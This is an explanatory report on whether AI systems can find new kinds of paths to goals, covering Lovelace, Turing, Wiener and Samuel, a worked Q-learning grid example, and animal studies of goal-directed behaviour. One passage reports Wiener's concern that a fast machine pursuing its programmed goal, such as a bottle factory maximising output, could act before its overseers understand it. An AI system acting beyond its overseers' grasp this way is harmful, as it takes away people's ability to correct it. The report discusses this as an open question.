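# Can AI Systems Find New Kinds of Paths to Their Goals?

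## What the claim says, and how an AI system is made

Open-ended adaptivity is the capacity to reach goals in unfamiliar activities by kinds of path that were neither built in nor rehearsed in training, with no fixed limit on the kinds that can be found. People have a good deal of it. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have any, and whether a computer program could have it at all. Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine could always eventually be recognised as one, because reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each thing it does. In 1950 Alan Turing considered a later version of this objection, that no machine could show as much diversity of behaviour as a man, and replied that it was only a complaint about storage capacity.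 Michael Wheeler, in *Plastic Machines*, traces the objection from Descartes to Turing and thinks Turing's answer is too quick, because a bigger store of rules does not settle which rules matter as the context changes.

The modern claim is that an AI system can reach its goals only by the kinds of paths that its makers built in or that it practiced in training, so it cannot find a new kind of path in an unfamiliar activity. A path is the sequence of actions, or the method, that a system uses to reach a goal. An activity is a kind of task with its own objects, rules and possible actions, such as a game, a trade or a field of research.

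Suppose a guest in an unfamiliar flat wants coffee and finds ground coffee but no coffee maker. She boils water in a saucepan, lines a sieve with kitchen paper and pours the water through the coffee. Nobody taught her to do this, and if there were no sieve she would probably think of something else. According to the claim, a robot in her place would be stuck, even if it could work every coffee maker of the kinds it had practised on.

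### Existing systems, or any program

People who make the claim may mean that the AI systems built so far lack the capacity, or that no program could ever have it.

Many researchers in the field think existing systems lack this ability. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, a manifesto with 27 signatories from neuroscience and AI, that AI systems can beat any human at chess and Go but often struggle in novel situations. Programs that learn to outplay people at the video game *Breakout* can fail badly when someone slightly changes the rules, or even a few pixels of the picture. A self-driving car has no inherent knowledge that a crate falling off the truck ahead is dangerous unless its training included such crates, and even then it may treat an empty plastic bag as an obstacle to avoid no matter what. The group offers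 the driving cases as illustrations and reports no road tests of them. They don't claim that AI can never gain the ability. They are asking for research money, and they look to the study of animal brains for what is missing.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test adaptation to novelty, argues similarly in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He calls deep learning models, the large neural networks behind most current AI, "inherently poor at adaptation" because they store patterns during training and only retrieve them in use. He reports that for a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the trick question with one kilo of each. The same chapter, which covers events into 2025, also describes how some systems began in 2024 to search for solutions, or to adjust themselves,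 while working on a problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI set at about $200 a task, and 88% at more than $20,000 a task. Chollet revised his view of existing systems and saw in o3 the first signs of genuine fluid intelligence, though he thought the cost enormous and noted that o3 still failed many puzzles that people find very easy.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives the clearest recent statement of the view that no program could have the capacity. He holds that no purely algorithmic system is capable of true agency, even inside a robot, for reasons that start from the way organisms make and maintain themselves. The strength of his conclusion varies within the paper. The abstract calls true general intelligence "extremely unlikely" in the current algorithmic framework, while the body says that a language model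 will never set its own goals. Both claims are limited to programs, since he predicts that artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

Evidence affects these two views differently. When a system fails at an unfamiliar task, the failure counts against that system at that date but is little evidence of what later programs could do. A single program that plainly had the capacity would refute both views, if everyone agreed on what counts as having it. But Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks and classes this as mimicry, so a good performance alone would not persuade him. The impossibility view needs an argument, and it matters a good deal whether that argument rules out any observable behaviour.

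### Paths or goals

The claim is often shortened to say that machines cannot find "paths to goals not set by their programming". This is ambiguous because "not set by their programming" could describe either the paths or the goals, which are the outcomes that the system's behaviour is organised to bring about. On the first reading, the claim is about how a machine reaches its goals. On the second, it is about where those goals come from.

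Several authors write mainly about goals. Jaeger writes that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they operate within "pre-programmed objectives". Both statements could be true of a system that was extremely inventive in how it reached its goals.

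Chai and Railton (2025) describe that combination as the normal one in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026. A person gives the system an end goal and some constraints, and the system develops the means, including any sub-goals it needs. Driverless taxis would be of little use if the rider had to specify every action. Chai and Railton regard the old saying that algorithmic systems yield only what people build or feed into them as "increasingly out of date", though they grant that people still specify most of the end goals. Similarly, a client decides what to order from a caterer, but the caterer has to work out how to feed eighty guests when the oven has failed.

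This report is mainly about the paths AI systems take to their goals. That includes sub-goals, since a sub-goal is a stage on a path. The question of where end goals come from needs separate treatment.

### What people write and what they do not

Whether a path was in "the programming" depends on what "programming" covers. People set everything in a thermostat, including the rule that links temperature to heating. Today's AI systems have more parts, and people write only some of them.

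The kind of AI system discussed here is built around a neural network, in effect a very long formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. People design the shape of the formula and leave the weights at arbitrary starting values. They also write a learning procedure and collect data for it. To make a language model, which is a network that predicts text, the procedure runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the predicted next word with the actual one, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error and *η* is a small step size. The procedure repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody chooses the resulting values one by one. Chai and Railton make the same point when they contrast pre-programmed rules with the relatively generic learning algorithms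 and large amount of data that produce current models.

Developers usually add a phase of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. People write a reward, which is a way of scoring outcomes. The system tries out actions, and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. A reward for winning a game depends only on whether the system wins, not on how. If a reward also scores the steps, people have set part of the path.

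The finished model works inside a harness, the ordinary software that gives it observations, carries out its actions and controls what information it retains. When the model and harness together choose actions over many steps to pursue a goal, people call the combined system an agent, though the word doesn't necessarily imply that it has a mind.

| Part | Where it comes from | During ordinary use |
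|---|---|---|
| Learning procedure | People write it | Switched off |
| Training data | People collect it, and write or correct some of it | Absent, except for its effect on the weights |
| Reward | People write it, or train a second model to give scores | Usually absent |
| Weights | The learning procedure sets them | Fixed |
| Instructions | Developers and users write them | New with each task |
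| Harness | People write the code | Running, and able to store notes |

From here on, "program" means the instructions people wrote, including the learning procedure, but not what the system learns through it. The two are not always easy to separate. *Deep Learning with Python* points out that in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, human programmers wrote the search through possible moves, and only the networks that judge moves and positions were learned. People also influence the weights indirectly. Chollet says that over 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and supplying better answers. A path that looks like the system's own may have come from one of them.

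Some familiar statements are true of one part of an AI system but doubtful of another. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) holds that an agentic system "passively follows the programmed routine", but adds that the agent nonetheless decides its next action. The harness does follow a routine, in which it observes, calls the model, acts and repeats. But the model generates the actions from its weights, and no programmer wrote them.

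### Training and use

During training, the learning procedure changes the weights. During use, the later phase in which the system does its work, the weights are normally fixed. A system may find a new path during training, perhaps after millions of attempts, and merely carry it out during use. Or it may find the path during use, in a situation that training did not cover, as the guest in the kitchen did.

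Critics who say that AI does not learn usually mean that it does not learn while in use. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) argues that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts do the learning for them by building a new model from new data. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that there is also a problem in training, where an agent's learning levels off and it finds no new strategies once it has exhausted a finite set of challenges. The paper proposes a training process that never runs out of fresh challenges, so this criticism, like the first, is about existing systems and how people build them.

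The phrase "essentially nothing" is accurate for a model's weights but too strong for its behaviour. A language model can respond differently within a conversation after seeing a few examples, a correction or the result of an experiment, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it from training and from external memory, where the surrounding software saves information for later. The paper also warns against reading too much into responsiveness, since a thermostat responds to every change of temperature without learning anything.

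What happens in one conversation with an AI assistant does not carry over to the next. *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* (2026) describes a senior engineer who catches and corrects an assistant's subtle mistake. A month later, in a colleague's session, the assistant makes the same kind of mistake with the same confidence. This is not a malfunction, because the correction was only in the first session's context window, the text the model can take into account, which was cleared when that session ended.

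A harness that writes notes to a file can carry the correction over. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* objects that the same model still processes any new information and tools as it always would. That is true, and it shows that the weights gain nothing, but it doesn't rule out that the model can use the notes and what it observes to work out a method its training never contained. Chollet is also sceptical. He holds that when language models appear to learn from examples, they mostly re-use small procedures memorised in training. Only tests on unfamiliar activities can show how far he is right, and for which models.

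The weights do not always stay fixed. In test-time training, one of the methods Chollet credits for the change of 2024, the system adjusts some of its weights using the examples in the problem it is trying to solve.

### Four conditions

"Open-ended adaptivity" is not an established name for the disputed capacity, and no author appears to have used the phrase for this claim about AI, but there are similar terms. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a survey of attempts to make lifelike systems in software, lists "open-ended adaptation" among the requirements for life. Wheeler writes of "context-sensitive adaptive plasticity". *A Matter of Time* (2026) is closest in meaning. It contrasts a merely adaptive agent, which works within an established repertoire, with an open-ended one that can revise the repertoire itself.

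The working definition has four conditions, assembled from proposals that later sections discuss in detail.

1. The behaviour depends on the goal. Under a different goal, in the same situation, the system would act differently and in a way that served that goal.
2. The path is new in kind. It is more than a variation on something in the system's repertoire, the set of behaviours it already has when it meets the situation.
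3. The activity is unfamiliar. Neither the program nor the training prepared the system for that activity in particular.
4. The capacity has no fixed limit. No list drawn up in advance would exhaust the kinds of path that the system can find.

The claim requires a new path to depend on the goal, which excludes behaviour that is merely new. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) bases its definition on the endless production of things an observer finds new, and lists as a main limitation that an agent could satisfy it without getting better at anything. *DREAM Architecture* (2020), a proposal for robots, requires behaviour that is both novel and adapted, where "adapted" means that it fulfils a goal. A thermostat's behaviour depends on its goal, since a new setting changes what it does, but that behaviour is not new in kind.

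*DREAM Architecture* counts a task as unfamiliar only if the system's designer knows neither the task nor its domain. Chollet likewise wants tests to use tasks that a system's creators could not have anticipated. This is not quite enough for language models, because their training text is so large that it may contain a worked solution nobody on the design team has ever seen. The condition above therefore refers to what the training contained rather than what the designers knew, which makes it harder to check.

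The absence of a fixed limit is the most difficult of the four conditions. *Hyperadaptability Through Self-Organizing Behavioral Search* defines an ideal case, a guaranteed ability to produce a behaviour for any achievable goal, in any context, within finite time, and states that nothing real has it. People would fail that standard too, so the condition requires only that the kinds of path not run out at a point fixed in advance. No finite series of tests can prove even this. Tests can only show whether a system keeps finding new kinds of path as the activities change.

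Each body of evidence in the later sections has to be checked against all four conditions, because a system can meet some without meeting the others. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) judges open-endedness relative to a human observer and counts AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow. By the conditions above, AlphaGo may have found moves that were new in kind, but it found them in Go, the one activity it had trained for. The paper also counts AdA as open-ended. AdA is an agent that learned in a large and changing set of simulated tasks and steadily improved at tasks held back from its training, so it comes closer to facing an unfamiliar activity. Staying open-ended for longer, however, would require a richer environment and a more capable agent.

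## Does a machine that learns only follow its program?

One old argument would settle the question without any tests. It goes like this:

1. A computer does only what its program says.
2. People wrote the program.
3. So whatever the computer does, people put there.

If the conclusion is true, no machine can find a path that nobody built in, and an apparently new path only shows that the onlookers had not studied the code closely enough. Both premises look undeniable. But "does only what its program says" can mean at least three things:

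- Obedience: every step the machine takes obeys the instructions.
- Specification: the makers specified the behaviour, either by describing it or by writing a rule that settles what it will be.
- Foresight: the makers could have foreseen the behaviour.

A machine can follow its program and still do things its makers did not specify and sometimes could not have foreseen. A music player on shuffle obeys its code at every step. Its makers specified that the order should be jumbled, but not that Bach should follow the Beatles. If the shuffle depends on the player's clock, they could not have foreseen that order unless they knew exactly when the listener would press the button.

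Hardware faults aside, the first premise is true if it means that a computer obeys its program. But the conclusion that people put a behaviour there means that they specified it, which doesn't follow from obedience. The argument is valid only if the first premise means "a computer does only what its makers specified", and that is the claim in dispute. People who add that a machine can never surprise its makers or escape their control are also making a claim about foresight.

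The meaning of "program" can also shift. If it includes a neural network's weights, the first premise is easier to defend, but the second is false.

### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace gave the argument its classic form in 1843, in the notes to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, she warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Researchers later named a test of machine creativity after her.

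Lovelace meant that people had to specify the engine's operations, but she did not think they had to know what it would produce. The same note sets out a program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many mathematical formulas. Each number follows from the ones before it, and twenty-five operation cards are enough to compute the sequence to any length. A person can write the cards without knowing the hundredth Bernoulli number, even though the cards determine it. In Note F, Lovelace suggested that much of the engine's value might lie in results that people had never worked out reliably. Her example was a list of about 295 coefficients describing the moon's motion, only 101 of which agreed exactly across earlier calculations.

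Lovelace was right about the Bernoulli cards, but she was writing about one design. She did not discuss programs that adjust their behaviour based on how well they have done so far.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) first took up a variant of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him because people do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it. Lovelace did not think that makers always know what their machines will do, so this reply, though a good answer to people who do think so, does not answer her objection.

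Surprise also depends on who is watching. Babbage used to show audiences a calculating machine that followed one rule for a long run of numbers and then switched to another. The switch looked like a breach of the machine's laws and surprised everyone except Babbage, who had arranged it beforehand. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) recounts how he used the demonstration to present God as a programmer and miracles as shifts in the program.

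*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's introduction to a short description of a program that played gomoku, a board game similar to Go. Weizenbaum, who later wrote the chatbot ELIZA, says that observers who finally understand such a program often feel a little fooled and call its behaviour "merely mechanical". In the gomoku case they would have been right to credit the programmer, because the whole strategy was his. But "merely mechanical" would be just as true of a program that had learned its strategy, since it means only that the program follows its instructions.

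Turing gave a better reply at the end of his paper. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. He saw that this looks paradoxical, since learning shouldn't be able to change a machine's rules if they already determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay the same.

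### Wiener and Samuel

By 1960, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used programs like Samuel's to argue against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

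According to Wiener, the simplest game-playing machine gives a fixed weight to each of several factors, such as the pieces gained and how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time to review its past games. It looks for the weighting that best fits the games it won as opposed to those it lost or drew, then uses that weighting to continue playing. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, a checkers machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. Its tactics could be quite unforeseen, and tricks that once beat it might stop working.

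He also admitted that the list of factors was rigid and that the machines were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full.

Wiener worried most about control. He argued that a machine that works much faster than people may finish its task long before they understand how it did so, even if they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt making bottles nobody wants before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

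Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the core of his reply, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints with cuts, he defended the slogan that Wiener had rejected, arguing that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in. He held that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

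Samuel took this side of the argument even though his own checkers program learned. He and Wiener disagreed less about the facts than about what "put in" covers. Samuel had put in the factors and the procedure for re-weighting them, but he had not worked out the final weights or the moves they led to. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the instructions and whatever the machine later encounters, his slogan is true. But it would then be just as true of the most inventive machine imaginable, so it cannot rule out new paths. If "put in" covers only what people settled beforehand, a program that learns to outplay the person who wrote it is a counterexample. Wiener has the better case here, though a modest one, because the program could improve only by changing weights, and Samuel had planned for that kind of change.

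Samuel had a stronger case when he denied that the machine has a will. Re-weighting a list of factors does not suggest that the machine had aims of its own. Wiener's warning does not depend on its having any, since the bottle factory goes wrong while doing what it was built to do. Samuel (1981) still held this view. Commenting on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, he agreed with Wiener's position there that the dangers of machines come from human "stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. He thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified.

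### A grid with a wall

A much smaller learner than Samuel's lets us check by hand what the makers put in. Its world has six squares:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A (start) | B (wall) | C (goal) |
| Bottom row | D | E | F |

The agent can move one square up, down, left or right. If it tries to enter the wall, it stays where it is. Reaching C earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and every other move earns 0. With the wall at B, the agent has to go around through D, E and F.

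The program uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps a number, Q, for each move from each square, which estimates how much reward will follow. All the numbers start at 0. The agent takes the move with the highest number and breaks ties at random. It also makes one move in ten purely at random, so that it keeps trying things. After each move, the program updates the number for that move:

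Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + 0.5 × [*r* + 0.9 × max Q(*s′*, ·) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s* is the square the agent was in, *a* is the move, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the square where the agent ends up. "Max" is the highest number for any move available there. The learning rate of 0.5 moves the old number halfway to the new estimate. The discount of 0.9 makes a reward count for less the more moves away it is, so shorter routes score higher.

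On the first trip the agent blunders about until it happens to reach C, and only the last move changes a number. Leaving aside the occasional random move, these are the first updates that matter:

| Trip | Move | Calculation | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up from F to C | 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | Right from E to F | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) | 0.225 |
| 2 | Up from F to C | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) | 0.75 |
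| 3 | Right from D to E | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.225 − 0) | 0.101 |

The numbers spread backwards from the goal, one square per trip. After many trips they settle at 1 for going up from F, 0.9 for going right from E, 0.81 for going right from D and 0.729 for going down from A. Two worse moves, going right from A into the wall and going up from D back to A, both leave the agent at A, and their numbers settle at 0.656.

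We can now move the wall from B to E and run two copies of the trained agent, one with learning off and one with learning on.

The copy with learning off goes down to D and pushes right, into the wall. The number for that move is still 0.81, so it pushes again. Only its random moves can free it. It needs about 800 moves on average to reach a goal two squares from the start, and it is no faster on the hundredth trip than on the first.

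The copy with learning on does the same at first. But each push against the wall cuts the number for going right from D by five per cent, from 0.81 to 0.770, 0.731, 0.694, 0.660 and 0.627. After the fifth push, going up has the higher number, and the agent returns to A. It goes back and forth for a while as the numbers for the old route fall. If it makes no random moves, its thirteenth move takes it right from A into B, a square it has never entered. Over further trips, it settles on the new route, straight along the top row.

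The code is the same in both copies apart from the setting that turns learning on, and nobody edits the code when the wall moves. The answer to Turing's paradox is that the update rule stays fixed while it changes lesser rules, such as "at D, go right", and so changes the path.

Both copies obey their instructions at every step, and anyone who looks at the grid can foresee the new route. But nobody specified that route, since the code contains neither the route nor the position of the wall. The makers supplied only the goal and a way of learning routes. A critic could reply that they specified "whichever route earns the most", much as Lovelace's cards specify the hundredth Bernoulli number. However, the cards alone determine the number, while the route also depends on where the wall is, which the agent learns by bumping into it.

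This refutes the argument, but it is far from open-ended adaptivity. The agent tries going right from A because its other moves now look worse, not because it has worked out that the wall moved. The new route uses the same kinds of move as the old one, in a grid the agent already knows, and anyone could list all the useful routes in a minute.

### Genes, upbringing and purpose

Samuel saw that his position had consequences for people. Anyone who disagreed with him, he wrote, must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and that people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Plenty of philosophers would accept that human actions have mechanical causes, although many of them would deny that this makes the will an illusion. If they are right about the causes, we can run the argument on people:

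1. A brain does only what its biology and its history make it do.
2. Genes, parents and teachers supplied the biology and much of the history.
3. So whatever a person does, genes, parents and teachers put there.

The guest who made coffee with a sieve and kitchen paper is a counterexample. Her genes built a brain that could learn, and her upbringing taught her about hot water and sieves, but neither contained the method. Turing made a related point when he asked who can be certain that their original work didn't simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. If we credit the guest with an invention even though its ingredients came from elsewhere, we need some other reason to deny a machine the same credit.

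Nobody wrote the guest's genes. But even if a laboratory had chosen every letter of her genome, she could still make the coffee in a strange kitchen, though her having designers might affect who gets the credit.

One could also resist the parallel by saying that people don't run on rules at all. Turing thought this objection confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction, such as to stop at a red light, and nobody has a complete set of them. A law of behaviour describes how a system in fact responds, and people may well be subject to such laws without knowing them. The Q-learning update is more like a law of behaviour, because it determines how the numbers change and contains no instructions about which way to walk.

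The parallel shows only that getting its way of learning from evolution or a programmer doesn't prevent a learner from finding new paths. It doesn't show that any program is as adaptable as a person. Evolution may have given brains a way of learning that no one has yet put into a program, or perhaps one that no one could.

A different reply is that programs, unlike people, are written for a purpose. *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019) argues that a human artist can decide not to make art, or not to be an artist at all, while software written to generate art has no choice but to generate it. The paper compares such software to slaves, born to serve as art production machines.

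This difference is real, but it concerns where the goal comes from and whether the system can drop it. As with the caterer, the means remain open even when someone else chooses the goal. Wiener used slavery to make nearly the opposite point from the art paper's. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

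### Is the old picture out of date?

Chai and Railton argue that learning makes the old picture of machines, as yielding only what people build or feed into them, increasingly out of date. They point to language models that show some ability to generalise to new applications, which they see as growing independence from the particular content of the human data. They also cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it played better as they took human input away. Chai and Railton think a more autonomous learner gets more unfiltered feedback from its own actions and so learns more deeply.

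They also concede that most current systems remain "essentially token-prediction machines" (a token is a word or part of a word), and that these systems still have a fairly shallow grasp of "what if?" questions.

A defender of the old picture can say that part of it will always hold, since a language model in 2026 follows its code as strictly as the Analytical Engine would have followed its cards. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, also argue that the word "autonomy" leads people to attribute something like human autonomy to machines, when AI researchers use it as a metaphor for several different kinds of computational behaviour. The warning is fair, but it applies less to Chai and Railton than to writers who use the word more loosely. Chai and Railton treat autonomy as a matter of degree and define it as acting more or less independently of outside control, so a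 checkers program that re-weights its own factors has a little of it.

The best answer to them relies on the words "or feed into them". Lovelace and Samuel were thinking of what programmers build in. With a language model, the critic can concede that programmers didn't build in the behaviour and argue that people supplied it through the training text, which contains an enormous number of methods they had already worked out. The grid example doesn't answer this objection, because that agent had no human examples to copy. AlphaZero doesn't help much either. It also had no human games to copy, but its developers gave it the rules of each game, and it practised the same games it went on to play. Meeting the objection requires showing that a language model used a method that goes beyond what its training text contained, and that depends on what counts as a different method.

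## Reaching the same goal by different means

A system that finds a new method has to be able to depart from its old one. In 1890 the psychologist William James treated this ability as the mark of a mind, comparing iron filings with a lover. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it ends at the magnet depends on accident. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change indefinitely.

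James took a harder case from the physiology of his day. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then cuts off that foot, the stump moves about uselessly, and after a pause many frogs bring the left foot across to wipe off the acid. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not do this, because pulling the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty.

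But a gunsmith could build a gun that did. A spinal cord with two wiping reflexes would behave just like the frog's if the second reflex started whenever the irritation continued after the first. James did not commit himself to the physiologists' conclusion, and he noticed that many kinds of behavior meet his own criterion when judged from outside. Shutting an eye against a cinder, throwing out the arms in a fall and running for a train all suit their ends, though the first is a reflex and only the last is fully voluntary. Seeing an animal switch to a second method doesn't show whether it already had that method available.

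### A separate arrangement for each action

Descartes's version, in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method*, requires breadth. He granted that a machine might do many things as well as or better than people, as a clock does in measuring time. But he thought it would fail at other things, showing that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. A machine, he said, might cry out when touched in one place and ask what someone wanted when touched in another, but it could not put words together to answer whatever anyone said to it. Since he held that every action needs its own arrangement of parts, he concluded that it was "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. He meant that this was impossible in practice, not that it was contradictory.

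The frog with two wiping reflexes would pass James's test because it has two ways to remove acid, but it would fail Descartes's because it has no way to do most other things.

Descartes's argument depends on the premise that each action needs its own arrangement. That was a fair description of clockwork, but it is false of many programs. A car's route planner stores a map and a single procedure for finding the quickest way between two points. A map with 1,000 places has 999,000 possible journeys, and nobody has to build in a separate arrangement for each. Similarly, a language model uses one set of weights to reply to whatever people type, and conversation was Descartes's own example. His conclusion could still be true without the premise, because a procedure that handles every journey doesn't help with cooking, and he was asking for something that would work for both.

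### Persistence, plasticity and diversity

James's idea is still in use in biology. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow him in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. They break it down into a long list of characteristics that a system may have to different degrees. Three of them spell out James's criterion:

- Persistence: the system keeps working towards a goal for an extended time despite difficulties.
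- Plasticity: it can reach the goal from different starting points, and its goal can be changed.
- Diversity: it has more than one way of reaching the goal. An animal may keep its temperature down by sweating, panting, slowing its metabolism or sitting in the shade.

Levin and Resnik list novelty separately, because an agent could have several ways of reaching a goal and none of them need be new.

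They require only persistence and plasticity for the lowest degree of intelligence, which includes a thermostat but excludes a lump of granite. This fits awkwardly with their definition, because a thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off has only one means of heating the house. They probably wouldn't be troubled by this, since they reject the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and ask whether treating a system as goal-directed helps people predict and control it. That approach is sensible for a biologist who wants to get tissue to regrow, but it doesn't settle much about AI, because the people who deny that AI systems can find new kinds of path already accept that thermostats regulate temperature.

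Levin and Resnik's advice on method is more useful here. They hold that the best way to detect agency is to disturb the system and see how it responds. James's examples all disturb the path to the goal, but an experimenter can disturb the goal instead.

### Acting for a goal or from habit

A rat that presses a lever and gets food might be pressing to get the food. Or the food might have strengthened the response so that the sight of the lever now triggers it. The rat's behavior would look the same either way as long as the food kept coming. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two explanations apart by making the food worthless to the rat.

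| Step | Experimental group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Hungry rats press a lever for one food and get a second food free | The same |
| Devaluation, away from the lever | Rats acquire an aversion to the food they had earned | Rats acquire an aversion to the free food |
| Test | Rats can press the lever, but no food comes | The same |
| Result | Less pressing | More pressing |

In this early work, the rats earned sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by following the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). Every rat, including those in the control group, developed an aversion to some food, and later checks confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. A general reluctance to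 eat, or the after-effects of illness, therefore cannot explain why one group pressed less.

Testing the rats without food matters even more, because if pressing had produced the now disgusting pellets, that experience could have weakened even a habit. No press was ever followed by anything unpleasant, so to press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing the lever brings this food, and that this food is now nasty. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the opposite result as the usual sign of a habit, where the rat keeps pressing even though it would reject the pellet if offered it.

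Practice can turn goal-directed action into habit. Adams found in 1982 that rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the reward was devalued, while rats with 500 did not. But the amount of rewarded practice is a poor guide to whether an animal is acting for the goal. Bouton reviews experiments from his own laboratory in which rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. These rats were still acting for the goal after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures can produce a habit in about 360. Habits did form when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports that when reward depended on the number of presses, control by the goal lasted through extended training and even appeared to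 grow.

An animal can also be sensitive to the goal at one step of a path but not at another. Balleine and colleagues taught thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Some rats then had the injection immediately, so that they associated the illness with the sugar, and the others had it six hours later. In a test without sugar the next day, the first group performed the second action less than the other group did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less. Apparently the rats had to find out that they disliked the sugar before the earlier step changed.

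The learning agent in the grid would fail the devaluation test, because it relies on stored numbers and would keep heading to C after C lost its reward, until it had made the trip and found nothing there. A system that works out the consequences of its moves afresh each time would pass. But the test measures only half of what James was looking for, because a rat that stops pressing shows that its behaviour depends on the goal, but not that it could get food in any other way.

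### The wasp that starts again

Writers on minds and machines often illustrate rigid behaviour with the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in, where her young will feed on it. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the story, she will repeat this seemingly prudent check however many times the experimenter moves the cricket.

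Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote of a digger wasp that inspects her burrow again each time an experimenter moves her cricket away from the entrance. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had made the anecdote famous in the cognitive sciences. The entomologist Henri Fabre reported the repetition in 1879, and the last experimental study Keijzer could find dates from 1985. Keijzer calls the anecdote "questionable" and contrasts its clear message with what the studies found. Fabre also described another colony whose wasps, after two or three interruptions, took the cricket straight into the burrow.

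Even the wasp in the story is rigid only about the order in which she does things. She finds the cricket wherever the experimenter puts it and brings it back by whatever route is needed, so at that stage her goal is fixed but her means vary. Inspecting the burrow a second time isn't foolish either, since something may have crawled in meanwhile. The behaviour looks mechanical only after many repetitions, and real wasps do not reliably repeat it that often. An observer who interrupted the wasp only once could think her behaviour either mechanical or sensible.

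### The coin at the end of the level

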